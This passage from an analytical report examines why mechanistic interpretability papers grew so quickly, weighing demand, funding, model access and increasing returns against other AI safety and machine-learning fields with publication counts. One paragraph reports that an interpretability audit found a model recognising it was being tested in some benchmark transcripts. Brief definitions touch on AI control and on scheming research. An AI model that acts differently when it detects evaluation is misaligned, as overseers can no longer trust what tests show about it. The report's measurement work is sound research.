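Khanbayov and Kurban argue that the boom in language models sustains mechanistic interpretability, because pressure to understand the models increases as they grow larger and people use them in medicine, law and national security. They therefore expect growth to be flatter and last longer than for topics that are part of the boom. They forecast perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027. Reaching that range from 100 papers in 2025 would require growth of 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.7-fold in 2025.

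The demand argument fits the timing, since papers on language models surged in 2023 and use of the interpretability label rose in 2024 and 2025. But Khanbayov and Kurban do not test the argument, and they rule out causal claims about the overall growth in papers. Their data would look much the same if access had been the main cause, because open-weight releases came out of the same boom. Use of the label also grew about twice as much as papers on language models between 2023 and 2025, which demand would not explain if it grew only in proportion to the boom.

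#### Companies and regulators

Amodei's essay gives reasons why companies and regulators would want interpretability. The law requires lenders to explain some decisions, such as those on mortgages, so they cannot use a model whose reasoning nobody understands. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where explanations are valuable, and told competitors to invest in it if they did not want this. Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

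Amodei's essay is fairly strong evidence about Anthropic's own hiring, because he runs the company and used the essay to advertise open positions. It is weaker evidence about the wider market, since he has an interest in persuading others that the subject matters. He complained that interpretability received less attention than the constant release of new models, and called for many more academics and independent researchers to join the field. This shows that he wanted more researchers than the field had, but it doesn't show that anyone responded. The essay appeared in April 2025, so it could have influenced only papers from late 2025 onwards.

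US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so this legal requirement alone cannot explain why growth accelerated after 2022. It could have contributed only if language models gave lenders a new reason to want explanations. Amodei opposed requiring companies to use interpretability at that stage because it was unclear what such a law should require. Regulators may have added to general interest in the subject, but he does not describe any rule that obliged a company to do this research.

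#### Places on a training programme

For its January to March 2025 programme, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research in favour of evaluations, which test what models can do, and work on overseeing and controlling models. Interpretability had been a large part of earlier programmes. It was the subject of a fifth of final projects in summer 2023, according to *MATS summer 2023 postmortem*, and featured in 52% of presentations the following winter. Because one figure counts projects and the other counts presentations, they do not show how much the share had risen.

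Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes how the programme chose its mentors. Eighty-seven researchers across all topics applied, wanting 223 trainees in total, but MATS had room for only about 80 trainees. Twelve advisers rated the applicants. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. It accepted relatively few of the interpretability applicants.

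The decision shows that one important funder of newcomers wanted relatively less interpretability while the field was growing faster than ever, so demand from people who organise AI safety research did not simply rise with the paper count. The decision is much weaker evidence about demand from students, because MATS limited the number of places and those it turned away could work on interpretability elsewhere. It also does not show that the organisers thought interpretability had become less useful, since they may only have wanted a better balance of topics.

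The cut was also too small to show up in the counts. If interpretability's share had fallen from half of the 80 places to a quarter, the programme would have trained 20 fewer people in the subject. If each of them would have written one paper, the missing papers would equal about 3% of the preprints in 2025.

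## Comparison with other safety subfields and machine-learning topics

Language models drew people into many kinds of research at once. If other fields grew as fast as interpretability for that reason, interpretability's growth needs no special explanation. Comparing fields can separate the growth they share from growth specific to interpretability.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose free models become available that help field A but are of no use to field B.

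| | Papers before | Papers after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 100 | 300 | 3-fold |
| Field B | 200 | 400 | 2-fold |

If A would have doubled without the models, as B did, it would have reached 200 papers, so the models account for the other 100 and raised A's output by a factor of 3/2. In logarithms, this effect is ln 3 − ln 2, the change in A's log count minus the change in B's. Comparing raw counts would suggest that the models had no effect, because both fields added 200 papers. Proportional growth is the better measure for fields of very different sizes.

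The calculation assumes that both fields would have grown by the same factor without the models. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the fields grew at similar rates beforehand. The studies of engineered mice and Landsat images made this kind of comparison, using cases where access improved on a known date much more for one group than for the other.

Increasing returns have no such date. They could only appear as growth that remains after subtracting the effects of everything else, so the ideal comparison field would have had the same money, access and demand as interpretability but constant returns. No such field exists. Researchers in other fields also share code and train newcomers, so a comparison field may have increasing returns too. Subtracting its growth would then remove part of the effect and leave only the amount by which the effect was stronger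 in interpretability.

### What each comparison can test

A useful comparison field shares most of the possible causes of interpretability's growth but differs clearly in one. It should also have grown at a similar rate earlier on, and papers in both fields should be counted the same way. Five safety subfields, including evaluations and adversarial robustness, meet some of these conditions.

- RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better.
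- AI control designs safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them.
- Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers.

| Comparison field | What it shared with interpretability | Main difference | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Demand, open-weight models | Companies use it to build products | Demand |
| Evaluations | Demand | Large grants in 2024 and 2025 | Funding |
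| AI control | Safety funders | Large grants from 2021 | Funding |
| Agent foundations | Safety funders | Needs no models | Access and demand |
| Adversarial robustness | Need for models to study | Older, with open models throughout | Access |
| Other language-model topics | Demand | Little reliance on safety funders | Demand and funding |

Each of these fields differs from interpretability in more than one respect. Agent foundations, for example, benefited from neither the rise in demand for language-model research nor the improvement in access, so either factor could explain a difference in growth between the two fields.

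### Interpretability and AI safety as a whole

The dataset behind the interpretability series also includes a count of all AI safety papers on arXiv, from one combined search that counts each paper once. Its RLHF series also covers reward models and preference optimisation.

| Year | AI safety papers | Growth | RLHF papers | Growth | Interpretability growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – | 25 | – | – |
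| 2022 | 427 | 1.2 | 43 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 890 | 2.1 | 275 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 2.5 | 1,010 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 1.7 | 1,777 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Interpretability grew more slowly than AI safety as a whole in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Three more papers would have closed the gap in 2022, but by 2024 interpretability had grown 3.7-fold since 2021 and AI safety had grown 6.2-fold. Interpretability then grew faster in 2025, so which field grew faster overall depends on the starting year.

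| Period | Interpretability | AI safety | Interpretability relative to AI safety | Interpretability relative to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 9.5-fold | 10.9-fold | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2023–2025 | 5.3-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 2024–2025 | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.47 | 1.45 |

A value above 1 means that interpretability grew faster. Interpretability fell behind the rest of AI safety for three years. It should have pulled ahead early if its returns had been increasing steadily since 2021, and more strongly than in the rest of the field. The pattern fits better with returns that began to increase late, perhaps once researchers could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained. It also fits a late rise in demand for interpretability, or a late change in the words authors use.

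The comparison helps account for the effect of AI writing tools, which should have raised the totals for AI safety and RLHF as well. These tools can explain interpretability's lead in 2025 only if they helped interpretability more. This is possible, because a coding agent can run many interpretability experiments cheaply on a small model, whereas studies with human participants still take time.

#### Conference papers

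The conference dataset gives yearly figures for AI safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers | Growth | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | – | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 3.7 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | – | 8.3% |

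Safety papers increased 3.7-fold in 2024 and doubled in 2025. Growth in the arXiv series also slowed in 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a second count. Among 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these three, it found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva wanted to show how rarely safety research deals with racism, but the paper also sorts safety research into subdomains.

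| Subdomain | Conference dataset, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
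| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing | – | 13 |

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both counts, but its share was shrinking. According to Silva, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. These shares correspond to about 19 papers in 2020 and 417 in 2025, a 22-fold increase. All other safety research rose from about 15 papers to 865, a 58-fold increase. The 2020 counts are so small that reclassifying a few papers would change both ratios considerably.

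Silva's figures also cast doubt on interpretability's lead in growth in 2025. The interpretability group had 779 papers over the six years, 343 of them from 2021 to 2024. Safety research as a whole had 286 papers from 2021 to 2023 and 580 in 2024. If interpretability had kept its 55.9% share until 2023, it would have had about 160 papers from 2021 to 2023 and 183 in 2024. Its growth in 2025 would then have been 2.3-fold, almost the same as the 2.2-fold growth of all safety research. If its share had started to fall before 2024, its growth in 2025 would have been slower.

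The conflict with arXiv has two plausible explanations. Silva's category includes any study that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, whatever its authors call it, while the arXiv search looks for a few specific terms. If authors switched to those terms in 2025, only the arXiv count would rise. Conferences also lag behind preprints, so papers posted in late 2025 would appear in the 2026 proceedings. Yearly subdomain counts that included 2026 would help decide between these explanations, and the conference dataset's public labels could supply those counts.

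### RLHF and commercial demand

RLHF was the subfield most directly tied to the boom in language models. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and it soon became a standard step in building commercial models. The number of RLHF papers rose 6.4-fold in the following year, while the number of interpretability papers rose 1.5-fold. The grant dataset lists no money specifically for reward modelling, the older name for part of this research. Companies and universities paid for it out of other budgets, so a field could grow much faster than interpretability without grants from safety funders.

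The timing is harder to reconcile with a single wave of demand, because RLHF's growth slowed each year after 2023 while interpretability's sped up. Interpretability may have responded to the same demand one or two years later. Companies needed RLHF to build a chatbot, but explaining how chatbots work became pressing only once many people used them. Such a delay is plausible, but the growth of the two fields can be explained without it. By 2025 RLHF was growing at the same rate as AI safety as a whole, so shared demand is unlikely to explain why interpretability grew faster than both that year.

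RLHF's 71-fold growth since 2021 also exaggerates the increase in research. The method dates from 2017, but early papers often used other names. The search also includes direct preference optimisation, a method introduced in 2023, so it was bound to find more papers after that year. As companies adopted RLHF, many of the new papers were about ordinary engineering with no connection to safety.

Commercial demand also varied within AI safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identified three areas with few or no company papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: multi-agent safety, safety by design and model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them). Interpretability was not among them. Comparing interpretability with any of the three would therefore credit interpretability itself with some growth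 that came from stronger company interest.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews six years of papers at TrustNLP, a small workshop on trustworthy language processing. Explainability papers, which include interpretability, numbered nine in 2021 and 2022 combined, fell to two in 2025 and jumped to 13 in 2026. Mechanistic work on sparse autoencoders, probes and steering drove the rebound. Robustness papers stayed between five and eight a year from 2023. Both topics appeared at the same venue in the same years, so the workshop's growth cannot explain the difference. But the counts are very small, and papers on machine ethics and safety also tripled in 2026, from three to nine.

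### Evaluations, AI control and funding

Evaluations research is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a field suddenly receives money. The grant dataset lists no grants for it before 2024 and about $96.7 million from then on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5M |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7M |
| US AI safety institute | $10.0M |
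| Schmidt Sciences | $10.0M |
| EU AI Office | $9.8M |
| AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed programme | $9.2M |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5M |

The same dataset has $1.04 million for interpretability, so evaluations received 93 times as much money. With the corrected figure of $6 million for Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants, evaluations still received 16 times as much. Yet the conference dataset contains 657 papers on interpretability and 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations.

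This counts against a simple version of the funding explanation, in which fields grow in proportion to their grants, but it does not show that money has little effect on research. About two thirds of the evaluation money went to public institutes in Canada, Australia and the EU, and the Canadian and Australian budgets run for four or five years. These institutes test models for governments and often publish reports instead of conference papers. Much of the money also came too late to affect papers from 2025 or earlier.

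The evaluation grants will provide a better test of the funding explanation. If grants drive publication with a delay of one to two years, evaluation papers should grow faster than interpretability papers in 2026 and 2027. If they do not, even though demand for evaluations is also high, that explanation will look weaker. The count needs to include government reports, since conference papers alone would miss much of the funded work.

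AI control received money earlier. Redwood Research, its main centre, got $25.4 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, as well as a grant from the FTX Future Fund. The conference dataset contains nine papers on control, and Silva found two. However, Redwood had set out a formal control agenda only by 2023, so much of the money must have paid for other research. Early money does not guarantee a large field within five years, but this case cannot show what would have happened if all the money had gone to control.

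AI governance followed a similar pattern. Its recorded grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of its publications. It has only 26 papers in the conference dataset, but most policy researchers don't publish at machine-learning conferences. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286 conference papers, although the grant dataset lists no money for it. Across these fields, grants from safety funders poorly predict the number of papers.

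### Agent foundations, robustness and access

Agent foundations research needs only mathematics, so better access to models could not have helped it. Based on Silva's percentages, the field had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while interpretability grew from about 19 to 417. This difference fits the access explanation, but it fits the demand explanation just as well, because the theory of ideal agents was of little use to people who wanted to understand chatbots.

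Donors also became less willing to fund abstract theory such as agent foundations once advanced AI seemed likely to come from large neural networks. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the agent foundations research had begun, shifted from technical work to communications and policy. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of poor access, low demand and shrinking institutional support. It does show that early interest from safety funders was not enough to make a field grow.

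Adversarial robustness offers a different test of whether access to models drives research growth, because researchers could download and attack image classifiers for years before open-weight language models became common. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), papers on attacking and defending AI systems were rare until about 2015, after which attack papers began to increase faster than defence papers. The gap was largest in 2021, before ChatGPT. The field therefore first expanded without the language-model boom.

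Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in the conference dataset in 2023. From then on, it had at least 596 papers, and adversarial robustness had fewer than 298. Adversarial robustness, whose researchers had long had access to models, therefore grew more slowly than interpretability once language models became prominent. New access may have given interpretability an advantage, or adversarial robustness may have had less room to grow because it was a mature field. Robustness researchers could also download the new models, so their access improved too.

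Research that doesn't require access to a model's parameters offers a more informative comparison. Red-teamers can often attack a closed model with prompts alone, and many evaluations require only the model's answers. Silva reports that the combined share of safety papers on robustness, alignment training, and a group containing safeguards and evaluations rose from 18% in 2020 (about 6 papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). The comparison is imperfect because alignment training does require parameters. Still, much of the fastest-growing research was possible without them, which suggests that demand alone could produce growth at least as fast as interpretability's.

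### Fast-growing topics outside safety

Ordinary machine-learning topics show how the language-model boom affected fields that relied little on safety funders. Khanbayov and Kurban counted the following papers at the five conferences they studied.

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 5.6 |
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 4.6 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 4.4 |
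| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 4.3 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Scaling laws | 19 | 63 | 3.3 |
| Diffusion models | 1,696 | 2,101 | 1.2 |
| All accepted papers | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.4 |

Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, is a particularly useful comparison because researchers can build such a system around a closed model and companies want it so that a model can use their private data. Research on retrieval grew faster than interpretability in 2025. Interpretability's growth was 0.84 times that of retrieval and 1.1 times that of scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with a model's size and training data.

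Interpretability looks ordinary by this standard, but all of these topics except diffusion models come from a list that Khanbayov and Kurban selected for fast growth, which makes interpretability look less exceptional. A topic had to have appeared between 2022 and 2024, reached at least three conferences and had between 5 and 300 papers in 2025. The stated minimum growth was 3.5-fold, although scaling laws made the list with 3.3. The same selection makes interpretability look more exceptional in a comparison with all accepted papers, because it would not be on the list if 2025 had been a slow year for it.

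A fairer comparison uses topics chosen before their growth. Khanbayov and Kurban tracked 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022 and checked which had tripled by their best year between 2023 and 2025. Only 30 had, including the broader label "interpretability", which grew 4.4-fold. Several topics that had been growing fast in 2022 did not triple, including federated learning (2.5-fold), contrastive learning (2.1-fold) and offline reinforcement learning (1.6-fold).

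Interpretability was among the fastest-growing 13% or so of established topics. This ranking is better evidence of unusual growth than the selected list, and the broader label is less affected by authors adopting the word "mechanistic". But the total number of accepted papers more than doubled over the same period, so much of the 4.4-fold growth came from larger conferences. The result also does not show whether interpretability grew faster than topics with the same exposure to language models.

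### Problems with the comparisons

#### Overlapping categories

When a comparison field includes interpretability papers, interpretability is partly compared with itself. For example, if interpretability makes up 40% of a field and triples while the rest doubles, the whole field grows 2.4-fold. Interpretability then appears to have grown 1.25 times as fast as the field, but the correct figure, relative to the rest of the field, is 1.5.

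The arXiv count of AI safety papers probably includes interpretability papers too. If it includes every paper in the interpretability series, the remaining safety papers grew 1.6-fold in 2025, compared with 1.7-fold for the full count. The ratio of interpretability's growth to safety's growth that year then rises from 1.47 to 1.57. Removing the overlap also slightly increases interpretability's earlier lag, so the overall pattern stays the same.

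Explainable AI shares interpretability's subject, but the two fields overlap too much for a clean comparison. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. They classed 19% as mechanistic interpretability and 31% as concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders. A paper could belong to both classes, so between 31% and 50% of the papers fell into at least one. The 617 papers also outnumber all 471 safety papers in the conference dataset for the same conferences and years, which means that many studies of how models work must not be counted as safety papers.

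Every comparison with AI safety depends on how the field is defined. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all". Silva compared the ten-conference classification with an earlier one by Roytburg and Miller. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva's first screening classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The classifications differed mainly because Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety that included most work on robustness.

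A broad definition of safety research can make the baseline grow much more slowly. ETO's *ai safety*, a page of publication statistics, counts 11,829 safety articles with a US author from 2019 to 2024, about three times as many as the arXiv search found worldwide from 2021 to 2024. The annual number of articles with a US author grew by only 66% from 2019 to 2024, though the number with a Chinese author grew by 365%. Interpretability's growth would look exceptional compared with the US figure but slow compared with growth in the arXiv safety count.

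Even classifications with similar definitions disagree about small subfields. The conference dataset has five times as many papers on dangerous-capability evaluations as Silva found, although Silva covered more conferences over a slightly shorter period. Part of the difference comes from 2026 papers, which Silva left out. Silva checked the labels with a second language model, which chose the same group of subdomains for 85% of papers. That agreement is good enough for interpretability, which has hundreds of papers, but labeling errors could easily be larger than the growth of a field with eleven papers.

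#### Venues that suit some fields

Conference counts favour research that fits into a short paper with an experiment and a measurable result, as interpretability research often does. AI control research may instead appear in a blog post, evaluations in a government report and governance work in a policy journal. Arb Research includes blog posts in its annual review of technical AI safety, but says the review still mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

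This kind of bias doesn't affect a growth comparison if it stays constant. If a conference count always misses 80% of control research and 20% of interpretability research, both growth rates are still correct. The bias matters when publishing habits change. Interpretability researchers moved from blogs to papers after mid-2023, which raised the field's apparent growth relative to fields whose habits stayed the same.

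Search terms can cause a similar problem on arXiv. The term "agent foundations" barely appears there before 2024 because it only recently became common, although the research is much older. Growth in the number of matching papers would mostly reflect wider use of the term.

#### Spillovers between fields

The method also assumes that growth in one field does not affect the other, but interpretability supplies tools to neighbouring fields. In May 2026 Anthropic published an interpretability method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When the company used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts. The method therefore improves evaluations. If such methods lead to more evaluation papers, subtracting the growth of evaluations will understate interpretability's own contribution.

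Growth in one comparison field can also spur growth in another. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that research on RLHF and reasoning set off a second wave of work on reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025. If so, treating these topics as separate evidence would count one cause several times.

#### Researchers who change fields

Researchers who move between fields distort the comparison more than researchers who join from outside, because each move lowers one field's count and raises the other's. If interpretability and evaluations each have 100 researchers and 20 move from interpretability to evaluations, interpretability shrinks by a fifth, but its size relative to evaluations falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67.

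The early 2025 MATS programme pushed people from interpretability towards other fields by cutting interpretability's share of its places. Each transferred place affects this comparison twice, because it lowers interpretability's count and raises another field's. Moves into interpretability from adversarial robustness or the older language-processing community would instead make its growth look more exceptional.

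Comparing interpretability with AI safety as a whole reduces the distortion from authors switching fields, because a move between two safety subfields leaves the total unchanged. It doesn't correct for people who enter from outside safety, who probably wrote most of the new papers. Researchers could use author records to count how many newcomers to interpretability had previously published on robustness, RLHF or natural language processing. They could then exclude those authors from both fields and repeat the comparison with people who were new to research.

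## Direct tests for increasing returns

Comparing interpretability with other fields can show that it grew unusually fast, but not that its researchers became more productive. A more direct test is to count what a field produces for each person who joins, and check whether that number rises as the field grows. Researchers have done this for several other sciences, with mixed results.

### Papers and new authors in six fields

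Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, studied six emerging fields. They searched publication databases by keyword and citation, matched authors' names, and counted each year's papers and the people publishing in the field for the first time. One equation fitted all six fields:

ΔPublications = C(ΔAuthors)^α

Here ΔPublications is the number of new papers in a year, ΔAuthors is the number of new authors, C is a constant for the field, and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives ln ΔPublications = ln C + α ln ΔAuthors, so a graph with logarithmic scales should show a straight line with slope α. Because the equation doesn't include dates, researchers can use it to compare a field that stayed small for twenty years, as quantum computing did, with one that grew rapidly from the start.

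Two of the fields are theories about the early universe (cosmological inflation and cosmic strings). Two concern diseases (H5N1 bird flu and prions, the misshapen proteins behind mad cow disease), and two are technologies (carbon nanotubes and quantum computing).

| Field | α | Papers when new authors double | Change in papers per new author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, above about 1,000 new authors a year | 1.37 | 2.58-fold | +29% |
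| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.50-fold | +25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.43-fold | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.19-fold | +9% |
| Quantum computing, below that size | 1.00 | 2.00-fold | None |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | 1.83-fold | −9% |
| Prions | 0.78 | 1.72-fold | −14% |

Suppose a field with an α of 1.3 has 100 new authors and 50 papers in one year. When the number of new authors doubles to 200, papers rise to 50 × 2^1.3, or about 123, and papers per new author rise from 0.50 to 0.62. After two more doublings, there are 800 new authors and about 746 papers, compared with 400 under constant returns. Increasing returns nearly double the output by then, but the eightfold rise in new authors contributes more. Bettencourt and colleagues likewise suggested that recruitment is the fundamental driver of a field's development.

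The exponent changed in only one of the six fields, quantum computing, where it rose around 1994 and 1995. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the rise to breakthroughs that include the algorithms Peter Shor and Lov Grover published in the mid-1990s, which would let a quantum computer beat an ordinary one at certain tasks. If they are right, papers per new author began to rise because of a discovery, and the field's size mattered only if it made the discovery more likely. The sparse autoencoder results of 2023 could have had a similar effect on interpretability.

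### Why a high exponent is not proof

Bettencourt and colleagues found the highest exponents in the two technologies, though they might have expected them in theoretical physics, where a new research group needs almost no equipment. They warned that the high values might reflect the intense funding and media attention these two fields had received. An α above 1 therefore cannot rule out the funding and demand explanations.

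Attention does not always raise the exponent, though. Fear of a pandemic drew great public interest to H5N1 research, yet its α was 0.87. Large laboratory teams may have lowered it, since a paper with many authors can add several newcomers to the count at once. Bettencourt and colleagues gave error ranges for most of their other estimates but not for α, so it is unclear whether a value such as 1.13 really differs from 1.

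The equation also compares all of a year's papers, including those by established authors, with new authors alone. Suppose a field has 100 authors, each writes one paper a year, and nobody leaves. If 50, 52 and 55 people join in successive years, new authors rise by 10% between the first and third years, while papers rise by 71%, from 150 to 257. This gives an α of about 5.6, although nobody has become more productive. If 50, 100 and 200 people join instead, new authors rise fourfold and papers threefold, which gives an α of 0.79.

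This may have raised the exponent for cosmological inflation. The field's total number of authors grew almost linearly for more than 20 years, so roughly the same number joined each year while established authors accumulated. The number joining interpretability each year has probably risen, in which case the same bias would lower its exponent. Counting all active authors as well as new ones would show how much the bias matters.

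Much larger datasets give exponents closer to 1. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* compared hundreds of subfields of different sizes instead of following single fields over time. The exponents were 1.036 for physics, 1.074 for mathematics and 1.010 for economics, so a subfield with twice as many authors had between 1% and 5% more papers per author. When the researchers counted each author once per paper, all three exponents fell below 1, because papers in larger subfields had more authors. Most of these subfields were long established, and young fields may gain more from growth. But these results show that size alone usually adds little to output per author.

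Paper counts are also a poor measure of knowledge, and Bettencourt and colleagues did not try to weight papers by impact. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) gave arXiv papers a disruption score, which is high when later researchers cite a paper instead of the work before it. Across 72 fields, the average score was highest at the start and fell steadily as the fields aged. A field could therefore publish more papers per person while each paper changed the field less.

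### Collaboration networks

For returns to increase, researchers have to make each other's work easier, and collaboration is one visible way they do this. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, mapped who had written papers with whom in eight fields. Each field began as small, separate groups. As most of the fields matured, these groups joined into one large network, where a chain of co-authors linked almost any two people. The exception was cold fusion, the discredited idea that nuclear fusion can occur at room temperature. Its groups never joined, even though it had many authors and hundreds of papers.

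Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, extended the analysis to nine fields, leaving out cold fusion. In all nine, the number of co-author links grew faster than the number of authors. In nanotechnology, each doubling of the number of authors multiplied the links by about 2.6. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that a field's co-author network joins up once its researchers share enough questions, concepts and methods to work together widely. The number of authors at that point ranged from 18 in H5N1 influenza to 6,285 in sustainability science.

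Shared methods could produce increasing returns, but a joined-up network does not show that they did. The networks for prions and H5N1 influenza joined up at 61 and 18 authors, yet these were the two fields with decreasing returns in the 2008 study. *Who is the best connected scientist?* notes that even when links form at random, one large connected group appears once there are enough of them. Bigger teams add links, so they could join up a field whose members learn nothing from each other.

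In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) tested the pattern on many more fields. They used software to sort condensed-matter physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, researchers went from scattered groups to a loose chain and then to a dense network. Another 17 topics got only as far as the loose chain, and nine showed little or no sign of joining up. Networks built from randomly chosen papers behaved very differently, so the pattern did not come simply from having many papers.

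However, the result depends on how long a collaboration counts as a link. Earlier studies treated links as permanent. When Citron and Way removed links that authors had not renewed within two years, the large networks formed much more slowly or not at all. Missing papers can also make a network look fragmented. The networks for ten experimental topics looked fragmented on arXiv but joined up in a database that covered those topics better. Before mid-2023, many interpretability researchers published only on blogs and forums, so a network of preprints from that period would have the same problem.

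### Critical mass

Some people argue that a region needs a critical mass of researchers before its research can sustain itself. Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance*, looked for such a threshold in research on semiconductors, embryonic stem cells and the internet. They used publication records to date each researcher's arrival in a region, such as a US state, and estimated how a region's chance of gaining the next newcomer depended on how many researchers had already arrived.

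A region's chance of gaining the next researcher rose with the number of earlier arrivals raised to the power 0.79 for semiconductors and internet research, and 0.84 for stem cells. A region with twice as many researchers was therefore about 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to gain the next one. The chance rose smoothly, with no size at which regions suddenly began to attract more people, and Servedio and colleagues found no evidence that a critical mass was necessary. They estimated the exponents from regions with up to 60 arrivals, the range where a threshold for a small research community would be most likely to appear.

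Early regions still dominated for decades because of their head start. Latecomers usually grew faster but rarely caught up. Chinese regions were the main exception, and Servedio and colleagues speculate that they succeeded through heavy funding, active hiring, and bringing back scientists trained abroad.

The study is evidence about self-reinforcing entry because it measures where researchers went rather than how much each produced. Larger groups attracted more newcomers in total but fewer per existing member. Regions differ from whole fields, since a researcher who avoids one region can study the same subject in another. Even so, the result weakens the case for ending a young field's funding once it reaches some self-sustaining size.

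### What could be measured in interpretability

#### Papers per new author

The simplest direct measure for interpretability is the one Bettencourt and colleagues used. The data could come from the database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, for which Anthropic's model Claude read about 3,000 safety papers and recorded their authors and years. Someone could select the interpretability papers and find the year each author first appears. The database underrepresents blog posts, so people who moved from blogs to preprints would look like newcomers.

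The number of interpretability preprints rose 8.1-fold between 2022 and 2025. If the number of new authors rose by the same factor, α would be 1, and if it rose only fivefold, α would be 1.3. A smaller effect, such as an α of 1.1, would be harder to detect, because it implies a 6.7-fold rise in new authors, and mistakes in matching authors' names could hide the difference between that and 8.1-fold.

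An arXiv search found no study that makes this calculation for interpretability. The closest is *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), which covers all computer science papers on arXiv and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. New and returning authors supplied 114% of the net increase in output between 2021 and 2025. The figure exceeds 100% because they also replaced the output of authors who stopped publishing.

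About three quarters of the entrants who arrived from 2010 to 2024 had already published elsewhere. Experience matters for output, since about nine in ten of the most productive authors in 2025 were already active in 2021. If interpretability attracted more experienced researchers over time, papers per new author could rise without any increasing returns. The calculation should therefore separate people new to research from those who changed fields.

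AI tools could also raise the ratio, whatever the field's size. Contaldi (2026) found that growth in arXiv submissions jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, after the release of AI models that could work on their own for long periods. Submissions in mathematics doubled within a year, but the AI categories showed no such jump. Ending the calculation in 2025 would avoid most of this effect, but not the gains from earlier tools.

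#### Time to a first paper

If mentors and shared tools make research easier, newcomers should publish sooner as the field grows. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that apprenticeships lasted between 1.4 and 5 years in the six fields they studied. They got these estimates by fitting a model from epidemiology, not by observing anyone's training. In the model, people encounter an idea, train, then publish and pass it on.

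Interpretability researchers could directly measure the delay between joining a training programme and publishing, since programmes such as MATS know when each trainee started and preprints are dated. The fairest measure would be the share of each group that published within, say, 18 months of starting. The average delay among everyone who has published so far would make recent groups look faster, because their slower members would not yet be in the data.

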